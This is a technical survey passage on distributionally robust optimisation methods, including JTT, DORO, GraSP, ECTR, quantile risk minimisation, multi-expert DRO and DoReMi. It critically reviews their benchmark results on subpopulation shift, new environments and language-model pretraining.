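| ERM | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
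| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| Learning from Failure | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

JTT closed an average of 75% of the gap between ERM and group DRO, from 48% on MultiNLI to 95% on CivilComments. Its average accuracy was 1.5 to 7.6 points lower than ERM's. But the more heavily tuned ERM runs in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* came within two points of JTT on both image datasets. The two papers used different settings, so the comparison is rough, but much of JTT's advantage on those datasets may come from a weak ERM baseline.

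The error set on Waterbirds contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land, a group that made up 19% of the error set but only 1.2% of the training data. About 53% of the error set was waterbirds on water, where the background matches the bird. Liu and colleagues suggest that the first network misclassified these because waterbirds are the less common label. Removing these images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%, while replacing each image in the error set with a random one from the same group lowered it only to 86.0%. JTT therefore seems to approximate group reweighting, and the mix of groups in the error set seems to matter much more than the particular images.

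This may also explain why CVaR DRO did worse. It reselects the worst examples at every step, so the mix of groups keeps changing. On Waterbirds, the share of selected examples that were waterbirds on land varied between 1% and 10%, and at times CVaR DRO selected only a fifth of that group. Liu and colleagues tested whether reselection matters by updating JTT's error set during the second round of training. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% when they updated the set every 10 epochs and 88.6% when they updated it every 50.

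The CVaR bound helped little in these experiments. The best $\alpha$ on Waterbirds was 20%, far above the smallest group's share, so the bound did not cover that group. On CelebA the best $\alpha$ was 0.852%, the share of blond men in the training set, but the selected examples included only 13% of the blond men because many images from other groups had higher losses.

JTT doesn't use group labels in training, but it needs them for choosing its settings. When Liu and colleagues chose settings by average validation accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell to 62.5% on Waterbirds and 40.6% on CelebA, lower than ERM's in the table. On Waterbirds, 119 labelled validation images were enough for 86.9% worst-group accuracy, though half as many gave only 76.0%. JTT therefore greatly reduces the labelling required, but someone still has to know which attribute to label.

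### Inferring the groups

Another approach is to divide the examples into groups automatically and then apply a method that uses groups. *Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (Zeng, Greenewald and colleagues, 2022) describes two such methods. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning (EIIL) starts from an ERM model and looks for the division of the data on which that model most strongly violates the IRM condition. GEORGE clusters the examples by their features and loss. A later method, XRM, trains two networks on different halves of the data and uses each network's mistakes on the other half. A network can't memorise examples it wasn't trained on, so this avoids JTT's problem with memorisation.

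All of these methods make assumptions about how the groups appear in the data, and some such assumption is unavoidable. Wang and colleagues' paper on tail reweighting cites a 2022 proof by Lin and colleagues that a method cannot learn invariant features without environment labels unless it has further assumptions or auxiliary information.

A small example shows why. Suppose shape and colour each match the label in 80% of examples, and whether one matches is independent of whether the other does. The data could come from two equally large environments in either of these ways:

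| | Shape matches label | Colour matches label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 80% and 80% | 90% and 70% |
| Colour is stable | 90% and 70% | 80% and 80% |

If the two matches are also independent within each environment, the pooled data are identical in both cases. No algorithm can determine from these data whether shape or colour is the stable feature, and more data would not help.

JTT and EIIL in effect assume that ERM relies on the spurious feature. If the first network relies on the stable feature instead, it misclassifies the examples where that feature predicts the wrong label. Giving these examples more weight would push the second network towards the spurious feature.

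Auxiliary information can help when it is related to the environments. Wang and colleagues tested total-variation IRM on house prices, with decades of construction as the environments. When the method inferred environments from each house's construction year, its mean squared error in the worst test environment was 0.57. Shuffling the years among the houses raised the error to 0.86. On census data, where the task was to predict income, shuffling the auxiliary information made no difference. Even before the shuffling, the inferred environments had almost nothing in common with the real ones.

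### When the hardest examples are mislabelled

The main objection to weighting examples by their losses is that mislabelled examples also have high losses. Suppose there are two labels and 2% of the data are mislabelled common cases. Model A gives these wrong labels a probability of about 0.10, a loss of 2.35, and model B gives them 0.18, a loss of 1.71. Under B, the 5% of the data with the highest losses would consist of all the mislabelled cases and only three-fifths of the rare ones, so two-fifths of the weight would go towards training the model on wrong labels.

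Zhai and colleagues tested the effect on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether people will reoffend. CVaR DRO and another method that emphasises high losses did worse than ERM, and their accuracy jumped up and down during training. The researchers then removed the 200 training examples with the highest losses, retrained the network, and repeated this until they had removed 1,000 of the 5,049 examples. Both methods became stable and did well on the remaining data. This procedure presumably also removed genuine hard cases, so it doesn't prove that mislabelling was the cause. In a more direct test, randomly flipping 20% of the labels in the cleaned data affected ERM only slightly but made both other methods much worse.

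Their remedy, DORO (distributional and outlier robust optimisation), discards the highest fraction $\epsilon$ of the losses in each training batch and computes CVaR or a similar objective on the rest. With $\epsilon$ at 2% in the example above, DORO would discard exactly the mislabelled cases under either model. The rare cases would then determine the CVaR at 5%, which would again favour B.

The result depends on the mislabelled cases having higher losses than the rare ones. If A's loss on rare cases were 2.5 instead of 2.0, DORO would discard two-fifths of the rare cases and keep all the mislabelled ones. The result also depends on $\epsilon$. The theory requires it to be at least as large as the true share of outliers, but setting it high to be safe can remove the cases that the method is supposed to protect. With $\epsilon$ at 7%, DORO would discard every rare case and select A.

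*DORO* gives theoretical guarantees for its objective but not for its algorithm. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) notes that the algorithm has no proof of convergence and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. DORO also depends on group labels for tuning. Zeng and colleagues note that, in the original experiments, DORO did not improve on ERM when tuned without these labels.

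### Separating outliers by their gradients

A loss is a single number, so it can't be used to tell a rare example from a mislabelled one with the same loss. Zeng and colleagues instead use the gradient of each example's loss, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to fit that example better. Examples from the same rare group should require similar changes, while random errors should require changes that differ from those of every group and from each other.

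For logistic regression, the gradient for an input $x$ with label $y$ (0 or 1) is

$$(\hat{p} - y)\begin{bmatrix} x \\ 1 \end{bmatrix},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the model's predicted probability that the label is 1. If the label is 1 and the model predicts 0.95, the gradient is the input multiplied by −0.05. If the model predicts 0.10, the factor is −0.90. Correctly classified examples therefore end up close to zero, while misclassified ones stay spread out according to their features.

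The method, GraSP, computes these gradients for a model trained with ERM. It then clusters the examples of each class using DBSCAN, which treats dense regions as clusters and isolated points as outliers. Zeng and colleagues discard the outliers and run group DRO with the clusters as groups.

A test of GraSP used artificial data with 1,000 examples in four groups, first with correct labels and then with 5% of the labels flipped. The adjusted Rand index, which is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random division, measured how well each method recovered the groups. Only group DRO with the true groups had group labels for tuning.

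| Method | Rand index, correct labels | Rand index, 5% flipped | Worst-group accuracy, correct labels | Worst-group accuracy, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | – | 66.7% | 53.3% |
| DORO | – | – | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| EIIL | −0.01 | 0.00 | 66.7% | 60.0% |
| GEORGE | 0.60 | 0.46 | 53.3% | 60.0% |
| GraSP | 0.69 | 0.69 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO, true groups | – | – | 73.3% | 80.0% |

GraSP recovered the groups equally well with flipped labels, while GEORGE did clearly worse. The accuracies are much less reliable. They are all multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests that the worst group had only about 15 test examples. GraSP's advantage over ERM with correct labels would then be two examples.

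On Waterbirds, better recovery of the groups did not lead to higher worst-group accuracy. With the original labels, GraSP had a Rand index of 0.75, compared with 0.28 for GEORGE and 0.01 for EIIL. Its worst-group accuracy was 68.5%, below GEORGE's 75.2% and EIIL's 69.2%, and far below the 86.7% of group DRO with the true groups. The Rand index may be a poor guide here because it counts pairs of examples, most of which come from the large groups. A method can therefore score well even if it puts many of the 56 waterbirds on land in the wrong group.

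The paper also has results for a contaminated version of Waterbirds, but these are doubtful. For both GraSP and GEORGE, the accuracies match those for CivilComments to four decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

GraSP also assumes that outliers are isolated. If annotators had consistently mislabelled one species of bird, its images might form a dense cluster. GraSP would then treat them as a group, and group DRO could give them more weight.

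### Weighting examples within each environment

The methods above don't use environment labels when these are available. Environment-conditioned tail reweighting (ECTR), the method that Wang and colleagues propose, gives more weight to hard examples within each environment and combines this with an invariance penalty. It uses a second network, the adversary, which chooses the weights so as to make the main model's objective as large as possible. In each batch:

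1. The adversary gives every example a score, and a softmax turns the scores into positive weights.
2. ECTR rescales the weights within each environment so that they add up to one. The weight of example $i$ in environment $e$ is $\pi(i \mid e)$.
3. The weighted risk of the environment is $R_{e,\pi} = \sum_i \pi(i \mid e)\,\ell_i$, and every environment counts equally in the overall risk.
4. The invariance penalty uses the gradients of these weighted risks instead of the ordinary ones.

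With $E$ environments, the full objective is

$$\min_{\Phi}\,\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\Big[ R_{e,\pi} + \lambda\,\big|\nabla_w R_{e,\pi}\big| - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,u_e\big)\Big],$$

where $\Phi$ is the main model, $w$ is the multiplier from IRMv1, fixed at 1, and $u_e$ gives equal weight to every example in the environment. The KL term, with strength $\beta$, keeps the weights from moving too far from equality. A third network sets $\lambda$.

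Rescaling the weights within each environment keeps the adversary from moving weight between environments. If one hospital's records were noisier than another's, weights chosen over the whole batch would favour the one with noisier records, and the hospitals would no longer be compared on equal terms.

Without the invariance term, the adversary's best weights have the same exponential form as the KL-penalised group weights described earlier, with the examples of one environment in place of groups:

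$$\pi(i \mid e) = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\beta}}.$$

A very large $\beta$ makes the weights almost equal, while a $\beta$ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the example with the highest loss.

Under model A, common cases have a loss of 0.1 and rare cases, which make up 5% of each environment, have a loss of 2.0. With $\beta = 1$, the rare cases' share of the weight rises to

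$$\frac{0.05\,e^{2.0}}{0.05\,e^{2.0} + 0.95\,e^{0.1}} \approx 26\%.$$

Under model B, whose losses are closer together, it rises only to 6%. With the KL penalty subtracted, the objective is 0.35 for A and 0.21 for B, so training selects B. It selects B for any $\beta$ below about 6.2, even though the two environments are identical.

Reweighting can also stop opposite gradients from cancelling in the invariance penalty. In the earlier regression example, the average gradient was zero even though the model fitted neither kind of case. With $\beta = 0.1$, the rare cases would have 33% of the weight, and the weighted gradient would be −0.28.

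### What the tests of ECTR found

Wang and colleagues compared ECTR with three reduced versions on LOGIT-Z, a simulated dataset with a spurious feature that misleads on a minority of the examples. One version chooses weights over the whole batch instead of within environments. Another uses unweighted risks in the invariance penalty, and the third omits the KL penalty. The table gives worst-group accuracies in per cent, averaged over three random seeds. The last column shows, for the hard setting, the share of the total weight on the 5% of examples with the largest weights.

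| Version | Hard | Medium | Easy | Weight on the top 5%, hard setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ECTR | 68.44 | 70.48 | 73.56 | 12% |
| Weights over the whole batch | 64.06 | 68.29 | 72.47 | 13% |
| No KL penalty | 62.95 | 68.40 | 72.19 | 28% |
| Unweighted invariance penalty | 60.52 | 65.00 | 70.32 | 68% |

The full method did best in every setting, and its advantage was largest in the hard one. The lowest score is hard to interpret because using unweighted risks in the penalty also made the weights far more concentrated, which alone could have lowered accuracy. The version with weights over the whole batch differs from the full method in two ways, because its KL penalty also applies to the whole batch.

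None of the versions gives all examples equal weight, so this comparison can't show whether emphasising hard examples helps at all. A separate experiment on the hard setting comes closer to answering that question. Wang and colleagues made the adversary learn quickly and varied $\beta$, using five seeds:

| $\beta$ | Worst-group accuracy | Weight on the top 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.3% | 100% |
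| 1 | 53.8% | 97% |
| 5 | 68.9% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 69.0% | 5.2% |

Equal weights would give the top 5% of examples exactly 5% of the weight, so at a $\beta$ of 5 or 10 the method hardly reweighted at all. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than the 68.44% of full ECTR. The two results are not strictly comparable, because the number of seeds and possibly other settings differ, but they provide no evidence that emphasising hard examples improved accuracy on this dataset. The collapse at lower values of $\beta$ does show that the KL penalty is needed when the adversary learns quickly. It also shows that the exponential formula can poorly predict the weights a trained adversary produces, since with $\beta = 1$ it predicted only a moderate increase in the worked example. One possible reason is that the adversary is also trained to increase the invariance penalty, which the formula leaves out.

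Results on LOGIT-Z also vary greatly between experiments. In a comparison of invariance methods in the hard setting, ECTR's accuracy in the worst environment averaged 42.3% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 22.1 points, while V-REx averaged 39.8%. Both averages are below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. The ranking was more stable than the scores, since ECTR had higher overall test accuracy than V-REx for all five seeds, by 2.3 points on average.

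The house-price experiment provides better evidence for the weights. Wang and colleagues compared ECTR with total-variation IRM, which weights the examples within an environment equally, using the same environments for both. The mean squared error in the worst environment was 0.60 for ECTR and 0.62 for total-variation IRM. When they assigned the houses to environments at random, the errors were 0.68 and 1.05. The much larger difference with meaningless environments suggests that the example weights themselves can help. On the census data, ECTR's worst-group accuracy was higher than total-variation IRM's by 0.7 points with the real environments and by 1.0 with random ones.

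None of these experiments varies only the share of a known rare mode, or measures the error on such a mode separately, so they don't isolate the dilution that ECTR is meant to correct. All of them are also the designers' own evaluations.

Wang and colleagues also tested how the weights respond to mislabelled data. They corrupted some of the training labels, left the validation and test data clean, and compared ECTR against equal weighting and against CVaR inside each environment. On these datasets, they chose CVaR's fraction so that its weights were about as concentrated as ECTR's. The table shows the corrupted examples' share of the weight divided by their share of the data, followed by accuracy in the worst environment or group.

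| Data and share of corrupted labels | Weight ratio, CVaR | Weight ratio, ECTR | Accuracy, equal weights | Accuracy, CVaR | Accuracy, ECTR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOGIT-Z, 10% | 1.27 | 0.99 | 40.6% | 38.3% | 42.1% |
| LOGIT-Z, 20% | 1.25 | 1.00 | 40.7% | 36.9% | 41.8% |
| CelebA, 10% | 2.03 | 0.99 | 50.3% | 46.2% | 51.5% |
| CelebA, 20% | 1.78 | 1.00 | 49.5% | 49.1% | 49.9% |
| Census income, 20% | 1.60 | 1.03 | 80.6% | 77.9% | 80.5% |

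CVaR gave the corrupted examples up to twice their proportional weight, which supports the objection about mislabelled data. ECTR gave them almost exactly their proportional weight, which is surprising because the exponential formula gives more weight to any example with a high loss, whatever the cause. The adversary may give similar examples similar weights, in which case it could not give extra weight only to the examples whose labels were corrupted at random, but ECTR might still overweight a whole class of examples with systematically wrong labels.

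Avoiding the corrupted examples improved accuracy only slightly over equal weights, by at most 1.5 points in these tests. On house prices, ECTR's error was lower than that of equal weights when 10% or 20% of the training prices were wrong, but higher (0.64 compared with 0.61) when 40% were wrong.

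## Results in environments absent from training

Group DRO limits a model's expected loss on every mixture of the training groups, but a new environment may not be one. For example, a hospital with a new type of scanner may produce images unlike those in any training group. In most tests on new environments, group DRO has done no better than ERM.

### How far the guarantee extends

Suppose a share $\delta$ of the cases in a new environment are unlike anything in the training groups, and the rest follow some mixture of those groups. If a model's error rate is at most $r$ on every group, its error rate in the new environment is at most

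$$(1-\delta)\,r + \delta.$$

With $r$ at 10% and $\delta$ at 30%, the limit is 37%. If every test image has a new style, $\delta$ is 1 and the limit is 100%. The model may do much better than that, but the group DRO objective does not ensure it.

When each group is a whole environment, a new environment can differ from every mixture of the training groups even if it contains no new features. In the version of Colored MNIST described earlier, a green digit has an 80% to 90% chance of being 5–9 in any mixture of the two training environments, but a 10% chance in the test data. If the groups were combinations of digit class and colour, the test data would be a mixture of them and the guarantee would apply. But regrouping the training data cannot make up for missing images, such as those from a scanner that no training hospital used.

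### OoD-Bench's comparison

In 2021, Ye and colleagues compared group DRO with ERM on four datasets with mainly diversity shift in the strict sense and three with mainly correlation shift. They used ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, for every dataset except Colored MNIST, where they used a simpler network. For each algorithm and dataset, they ran three searches, each trying 20 random combinations of settings, and averaged the best accuracy from each search.

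The table gives these averages in per cent, with standard errors. OfficeHome contains everyday objects in four image styles, and Terra Incognita contains wild animals photographed by automatic cameras at four locations.

| Dataset | Main shift | ERM | Group DRO | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | Diversity | 81.5 ± 0.0 | 80.4 ± 0.3 | −1 |
| OfficeHome | Diversity | 63.3 ± 0.2 | 63.2 ± 0.2 | 0 |
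| Terra Incognita | Diversity | 42.6 ± 0.9 | 36.8 ± 1.1 | −1 |
| Camelyon17 | Diversity | 94.7 ± 0.1 | 95.2 ± 0.2 | +1 |
| Colored MNIST | Correlation | 29.9 ± 0.9 | 32.5 ± 0.2 | +1 |
| CelebA | Correlation | 87.2 ± 0.6 | 87.5 ± 1.1 | 0 |
| NICO | Correlation | 72.1 ± 1.6 | 71.0 ± 0.4 | 0 |

An algorithm scores +1 on a dataset if its accuracy is above ERM's error bar, −1 if below, and 0 if within. Group DRO's total is −1 for diversity shift and +1 for correlation shift.

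These totals are a crude summary. A loss of 5.8 points on Terra Incognita counts as much as a gain of 0.5 on Camelyon17. The scoring also leaves out the error bar of the algorithm being compared with ERM, so on PACS the algorithm CORAL earned +1 with 81.6 ± 0.6 against ERM's 81.5 ± 0.0. Group DRO's +1 for correlation shift comes entirely from Colored MNIST, where its 32.5% is well below the 50% expected from guessing. Ye and colleagues warn that the scores do not show whether one algorithm is definitely better than another.

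Average accuracy can also hide an improvement on the worst group. The CelebA test set has 362 images for each of the four combinations of hair colour and gender, so average accuracy is the mean of the four group accuracies. For example, ERM could have accuracies of 98%, 97%, 93% and 60.8%, and group DRO 90%, 89%, 87% and 84%. The averages would match the table, at 87.2% and 87.5%, even though group DRO would be 23 points more accurate on the worst group. The reported averages therefore don't show whether group DRO made such a gain.

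However, OoD-Bench seems to have tested group DRO under correlation shift with groups so coarse that a large gain was unlikely. Ye and colleagues adapted their code from DomainBed, an earlier benchmark that uses environments as groups, so they presumably did the same. Blond men and non-blond women make up 3.8% of one CelebA training environment and 7.6% of the other. ERM gives them 5.7% of the weight when the environments count equally, and group DRO can raise this to at most 7.6%, although they make up half of the test set. In NICO, the rare combinations of object and background make up 2.4% and 4.9% of the training environments but 90% of the test set.

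### DomainBed and WILDS

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed in 2020 to compare algorithms under identical conditions on seven image datasets. They held out each environment in turn for testing and used ResNet-50 for all the datasets except the two made up of digits. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

They also compared three ways of choosing settings: by accuracy on held-out data from the training environments, on each training environment left out in turn, and on data from the test environment, which would not normally be available. The table shows mean accuracies in per cent, with and without DomainNet, one of the seven datasets.

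| Data used to choose settings | ERM | Group DRO | ERM without DomainNet | Group DRO without DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out training data | 67.0 | 65.5 | 71.3 | 70.9 |
| Left-out environments | 63.8 | 61.8 | 67.6 | 66.7 |
| Test environment | 68.9 | 68.4 | 73.6 | 74.1 |

Most of group DRO's deficit comes from DomainNet, where it scored 33.7% to ERM's 41.2% with settings chosen on held-out training data. This may be because some of DomainNet's environments are inherently difficult and group DRO concentrates on them at the expense of the others, as in the earlier example of bad cameras.

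Group DRO scored well below ERM on Terra Incognita in OoD-Bench, but this large gap did not recur with ResNet-50 and settings chosen on held-out training data, where group DRO scored 47.0% and ERM 47.2%. Ye and colleagues had chosen a smaller network for OoD-Bench partly because they expected it to widen the differences between algorithms, which may explain some of the discrepancy.

*WILDS* (2020) collects datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals and new camera sites. It tests group DRO on new environments for completeness, although the method was designed for subpopulation shift. On Camelyon17, for example, group DRO minimises the loss on the worst training hospital, but the test images come from a hospital absent from training. The methods designed for distribution shift did not improve on ERM on the datasets with new environments. The only improvement was on CivilComments,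 where the worst group is a minority already present in training.

*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Jeong, Kahng and Kim, 2025) lists scores for three of these datasets. iWildCam contains animal photographs from many camera sites and is scored by macro F1, which gives each species equal weight. The task in PovertyMap is to predict poverty from satellite images.

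| Dataset | Measure | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 70.8% | 68.4% |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | 31.0 | 23.9 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, all data | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worst group | 0.45 | 0.39 |

The difference on Camelyon17 is small compared with the standard deviation of about seven points between runs, but the difference on iWildCam is much larger than the variation between runs. Group DRO does far better in the same paper's tests on subpopulation shift, where its mean worst-group accuracy over eight datasets was 67.4%, compared with 57.6% for ERM. The mixture guarantee would predict this contrast, though part of it may arise because the subpopulation tests measured worst-group accuracy and the others mostly measured average performance.

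Pretraining affected accuracy on Camelyon17 more than the choice between these two methods. ERM's accuracy rose from 70.8% to 84.2% when the network was pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Jeong and colleagues took their WILDS baselines from earlier work and used ResNet-50 in their controlled tests. Their comparison therefore provides little evidence about group DRO with today's much larger pretrained models.

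### Controlling a high quantile of the risk

No method can guarantee a low loss in every conceivable environment without restricting how environments may differ. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, therefore aim for a low loss in most environments. They assume that the training and test environments are draws from the same distribution $Q$, such as a distribution over hospitals. A model's risk in a randomly drawn environment then has a distribution of its own, and quantile risk minimisation minimises a chosen quantile of it:

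$$\min_{f,\,t}\; t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr_{e \sim Q}\left[R_e(f) \le t\right] \ge \alpha.$$

With $\alpha = 0.9$, the method minimises the value $t$ such that the model's risk is at most $t$ in 90% of environments. An $\alpha$ of 0.5 minimises the median risk across environments, and an $\alpha$ of 1 minimises the worst-case risk.

Since $Q$ is unknown, the practical algorithm uses the training environments to estimate the distribution of risks. It fits a smooth curve to the observed risks, so the estimate allows for risks higher than any seen in training. Group DRO minimises the largest training risk and doesn't account for higher ones.

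If the risks follow a normal distribution, the $\alpha$-quantile is the mean plus $z_\alpha$ standard deviations, where $z_\alpha$ is 0 for the median and 1.28 for the 90% quantile. Suppose one model's risk has a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10 across environments, and another's has a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The first has the lower median, but its 90% quantile is 0.33, compared with 0.28 for the second. The method selects the second model for any $\alpha$ above about 73%.

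Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one as the number of environments and the number of examples in each increase. More examples per environment are not enough, because each environment provides only one risk value. Even for a model chosen in advance, the highest of its risks in three randomly drawn environments has a $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ chance of being below the true 90% quantile. It takes 29 environments to bring this chance below 5%. With only a few environments, as in PACS, the estimate depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve. Eastwood and colleagues acknowledge that $\alpha$ then has a less precise meaning, but report that the method still outperformed earlier ones on several benchmarks.

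They also prove that the method can recover the true causal coefficients when $\alpha$ is close to 1, where it favours models with the same risk in every environment. This holds for a linear model with squared-error loss if the causal coefficients have the same risk in every environment and the environments differ enough to rule out other solutions.

The guarantee depends on the test environment coming from $Q$. If every hospital in $Q$ uses current scanners, the 90% figure does not apply to a hospital that buys a new type of scanner. Like V-REx, the method also uses only each environment's average risk. If rare cases make up 5% of every environment, it therefore still selects model A over model B for any $\alpha$.

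### Wider uncertainty sets

Critics have called the set of mixtures both too large and too small. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Stochastic Optimization* (2026) objects that users cannot adjust how cautious group DRO is, which can lead to overly conservative models. For example, group DRO guards against test data made up entirely of one group, even when such data is implausible. Jeong and colleagues point out that the set excludes shifts that are not mixtures of the training groups. Both criticisms can be right, since the set may contain implausible mixtures and still omit the data distribution of a plausible new hospital.

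Jeong and colleagues' method, multi-expert DRO (MEDRO), gives each of the $m$ training environments its own output layer, or expert, on top of shared features. It then measures the risk $R_{ij}$ of expert $i$ on data from environment $j$, so three hospitals give nine risks instead of three. The objective is equivalent to

$$\min_\theta \left[\sum_{i=1}^{m} R_{ii}(\theta) + \gamma \max_{i,j} R_{ij}(\theta)\right],$$

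where $\gamma$ sets the weight of the worst pairing. The first term keeps each expert accurate in its own environment, and the second discourages experts from failing elsewhere. At test time the method averages the experts' outputs or uses another small network to weight them.

The method assumes that an expert's failures in another training environment resemble those a new environment would cause. But every $R_{ij}$ uses data from a training environment, so the method uses more classifiers but no new inputs. With cross-entropy loss, the averaged experts' loss on any mixture of the training environments is at most the largest $R_{ij}$, because cross-entropy is convex in the outputs. Group DRO has the same kind of guarantee, and neither guarantee extends to a new scanner.

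MEDRO did much better than group DRO on WILDS, with 87.8% on Camelyon17, 31.5 on iWildCam and a worst-group correlation of 0.49 on PovertyMap. Its lead over the best ERM results was much smaller, at 3.6 points, 0.5 points and 0.04. On the eight subpopulation datasets, Jeong and colleagues tested whether the improvement came only from having several output layers. Group DRO with several independently trained output layers reached 67.8%, compared with 67.4% for the ordinary version and 69.5% for MEDRO. The additional risks therefore seem to help, but this test did not cover new environments.

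Other methods allow for new inputs. *Prompt Disentanglement via Language Guidance and Representation Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2025) considers every distribution within a certain Wasserstein distance of the training data. This distance is the smallest average distance examples must move to turn one distribution into the other. If moving an example by one unit changes its loss by at most $L$, the expected loss anywhere within a distance $\rho$ is at most $L\rho$ higher than in training. The guarantee holds only within that radius, and nobody knows in advance how far a new hospital's data will be from the training data. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) notes that the model underfits if the set of distributions is too broad, and that real shifts are missed if the set is too narrow.

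Unlabelled data from the new environment can help determine where to place the uncertainty set. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) assumes that the relation between inputs and labels in the new environment is close to a mixture of the relations in the training environments. Two radii control how much uncertainty the method allows, including uncertainty about the inputs. The method can cover a change in the inputs that leaves their relation to the labels mostly unchanged, but it needs data from the new environment before training.

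Loukas, Martinkus and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizing to any diverse distribution*, drop the requirement that the test data be close to the training data. They assume instead that the test data come from a known domain of possible inputs and are sufficiently spread out over it. Their measure of spread is entropy, which is highest when every part of the domain is equally likely. Let $h$ be the largest allowed gap between this maximum and the entropy of the test distribution. If a classifier's error rate is $r$ on evenly spread data, its error rate on any allowed test distribution is at most

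$$\min\left\{\frac{h + \ln 2}{-\ln r},\; r + \sqrt{\frac{h}{2}}\right\}.$$

Test data spread evenly over half of the domain have an entropy gap of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If the classifier gets 1% of inputs wrong ($r = 1\%$), the limit on its test error for this gap is 30%. The actual worst case is about 28%, which is the most weight that a distribution with the same entropy can place on those inputs.

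Loukas and colleagues also prove that, for a given training error rate below one half, evenly spread training data give the best worst-case guarantee. The proof does not account for the limited number of training examples or any tendency of a particular network to generalise well. Nobody can sample evenly from all possible photographs, so Loukas and colleagues propose giving more weight to examples from sparsely covered parts of the domain. In their experiments, this weighting could improve on ERM when they estimated the density of the training data reasonably well.

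Such weights still cannot represent a style with no training examples. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question why anyone should expect a network trained only on photographs to classify cartoons. They suggest that the easiest practical solution would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons.

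## Group DRO in training language models

Most of the results so far come from classifiers that can fit their training data almost perfectly, so weighting the groups has little effect. Language models, however, are pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and their loss cannot get close to zero because most sentences could continue in several ways. One model described below, with 8 billion parameters, still had an average loss of 1.64 on held-out text after training on about 100 billion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 19% for the correct token.

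Different kinds of text can therefore compete for a model's capacity throughout training. They don't necessarily compete in later stages such as fine-tuning, where the dataset may be small enough for the model to memorise.

### Topics as groups

Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that adding unrelated text to the training data can make a model worse at the text it will be used on. They put the same 500,000 sentences from Yelp reviews in every training set, added different amounts of news, and tested on new reviews. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. A perplexity of 32 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 32 equally likely words.

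A model trained on reviews alone had a perplexity of 32. Perplexity rose to 43 when the training set contained nine times as much news as reviews. A little news helped, and the harm appeared only when reviews made up less than about 40% of the data. Competition for capacity may not fully explain the harm. If every run had the same number of training steps, as the settings suggest, the model also trained on each review only a tenth as often in the most diluted mix.

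The researchers sorted the sentences into ten topics without human labels, using latent Dirichlet allocation, an algorithm that finds words that tend to occur together. They chose ten because this gave stable and coherent clusters. Their method, topic CVaR, then trains on the worst mixture of topics, with a limit on how far a topic's weight can rise above its share of the training data. At $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic with 10% of the training data can have at most 50% of the weight.

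News is harder to predict than reviews, so a method that compared raw losses would concentrate on news even when the model could hardly improve there. Oren and colleagues therefore subtracted an estimate of each topic's unavoidable loss, an early form of excess loss. They estimated this loss with a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous word alone. A bigram model predicts poorly, but this does no harm if its error is the same for every topic.

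With 10% reviews, topic CVaR reduced perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the increase that the news had caused. It also reduced perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. Both parts of the method mattered:

- Without topics, the method trained on the worst individual sentences, many of them garbled, and perplexity exceeded 80.
- Without the baseline, the model focused almost entirely on news.

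When the training data contained only reviews, topic CVaR with $\alpha = 0.2$ was about 2 points worse than ordinary training.

Topic CVaR did not improve results on every kind of review. In the examples the researchers picked out, it did better than ordinary training on typical sentences about food and service, but worse on sentences about an accident or an address. One would expect this if averaging within a topic still neglects its unusual sentences. All these results come from experiments by the method's designers.

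### Choosing the mix of pretraining data

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose training data for another model. They worked mainly with The Pile, an 800-gigabyte collection of text from 22 sources, including Wikipedia, GitHub and medical papers. The sources are the groups, so the people who assembled the collection in effect defined them. The method has four steps:

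1. Train a small reference model on the default mix of sources.
2. Train a proxy model of the same size with group DRO, using the amount by which its loss exceeds the reference model's as the loss for each source.
3. Average the source weights over the whole proxy run.
4. Draw a new training set in these proportions and train the large model on it in the ordinary way.

The reference loss serves the same purpose as the bigram baseline above. The algorithm requires non-negative losses, so it counts only the tokens on which the proxy does worse than the reference model. When Xie and colleagues used only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's, the large model's accuracy improved less.

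Average accuracy on five language tasks rose by 6.5 points with a proxy of 280 million parameters and a main model of 8 billion. The main model took 75,000 steps to match the final accuracy that a model trained on the default mix reached after 200,000. Training the two small models took 8% of the computation needed for the large one.

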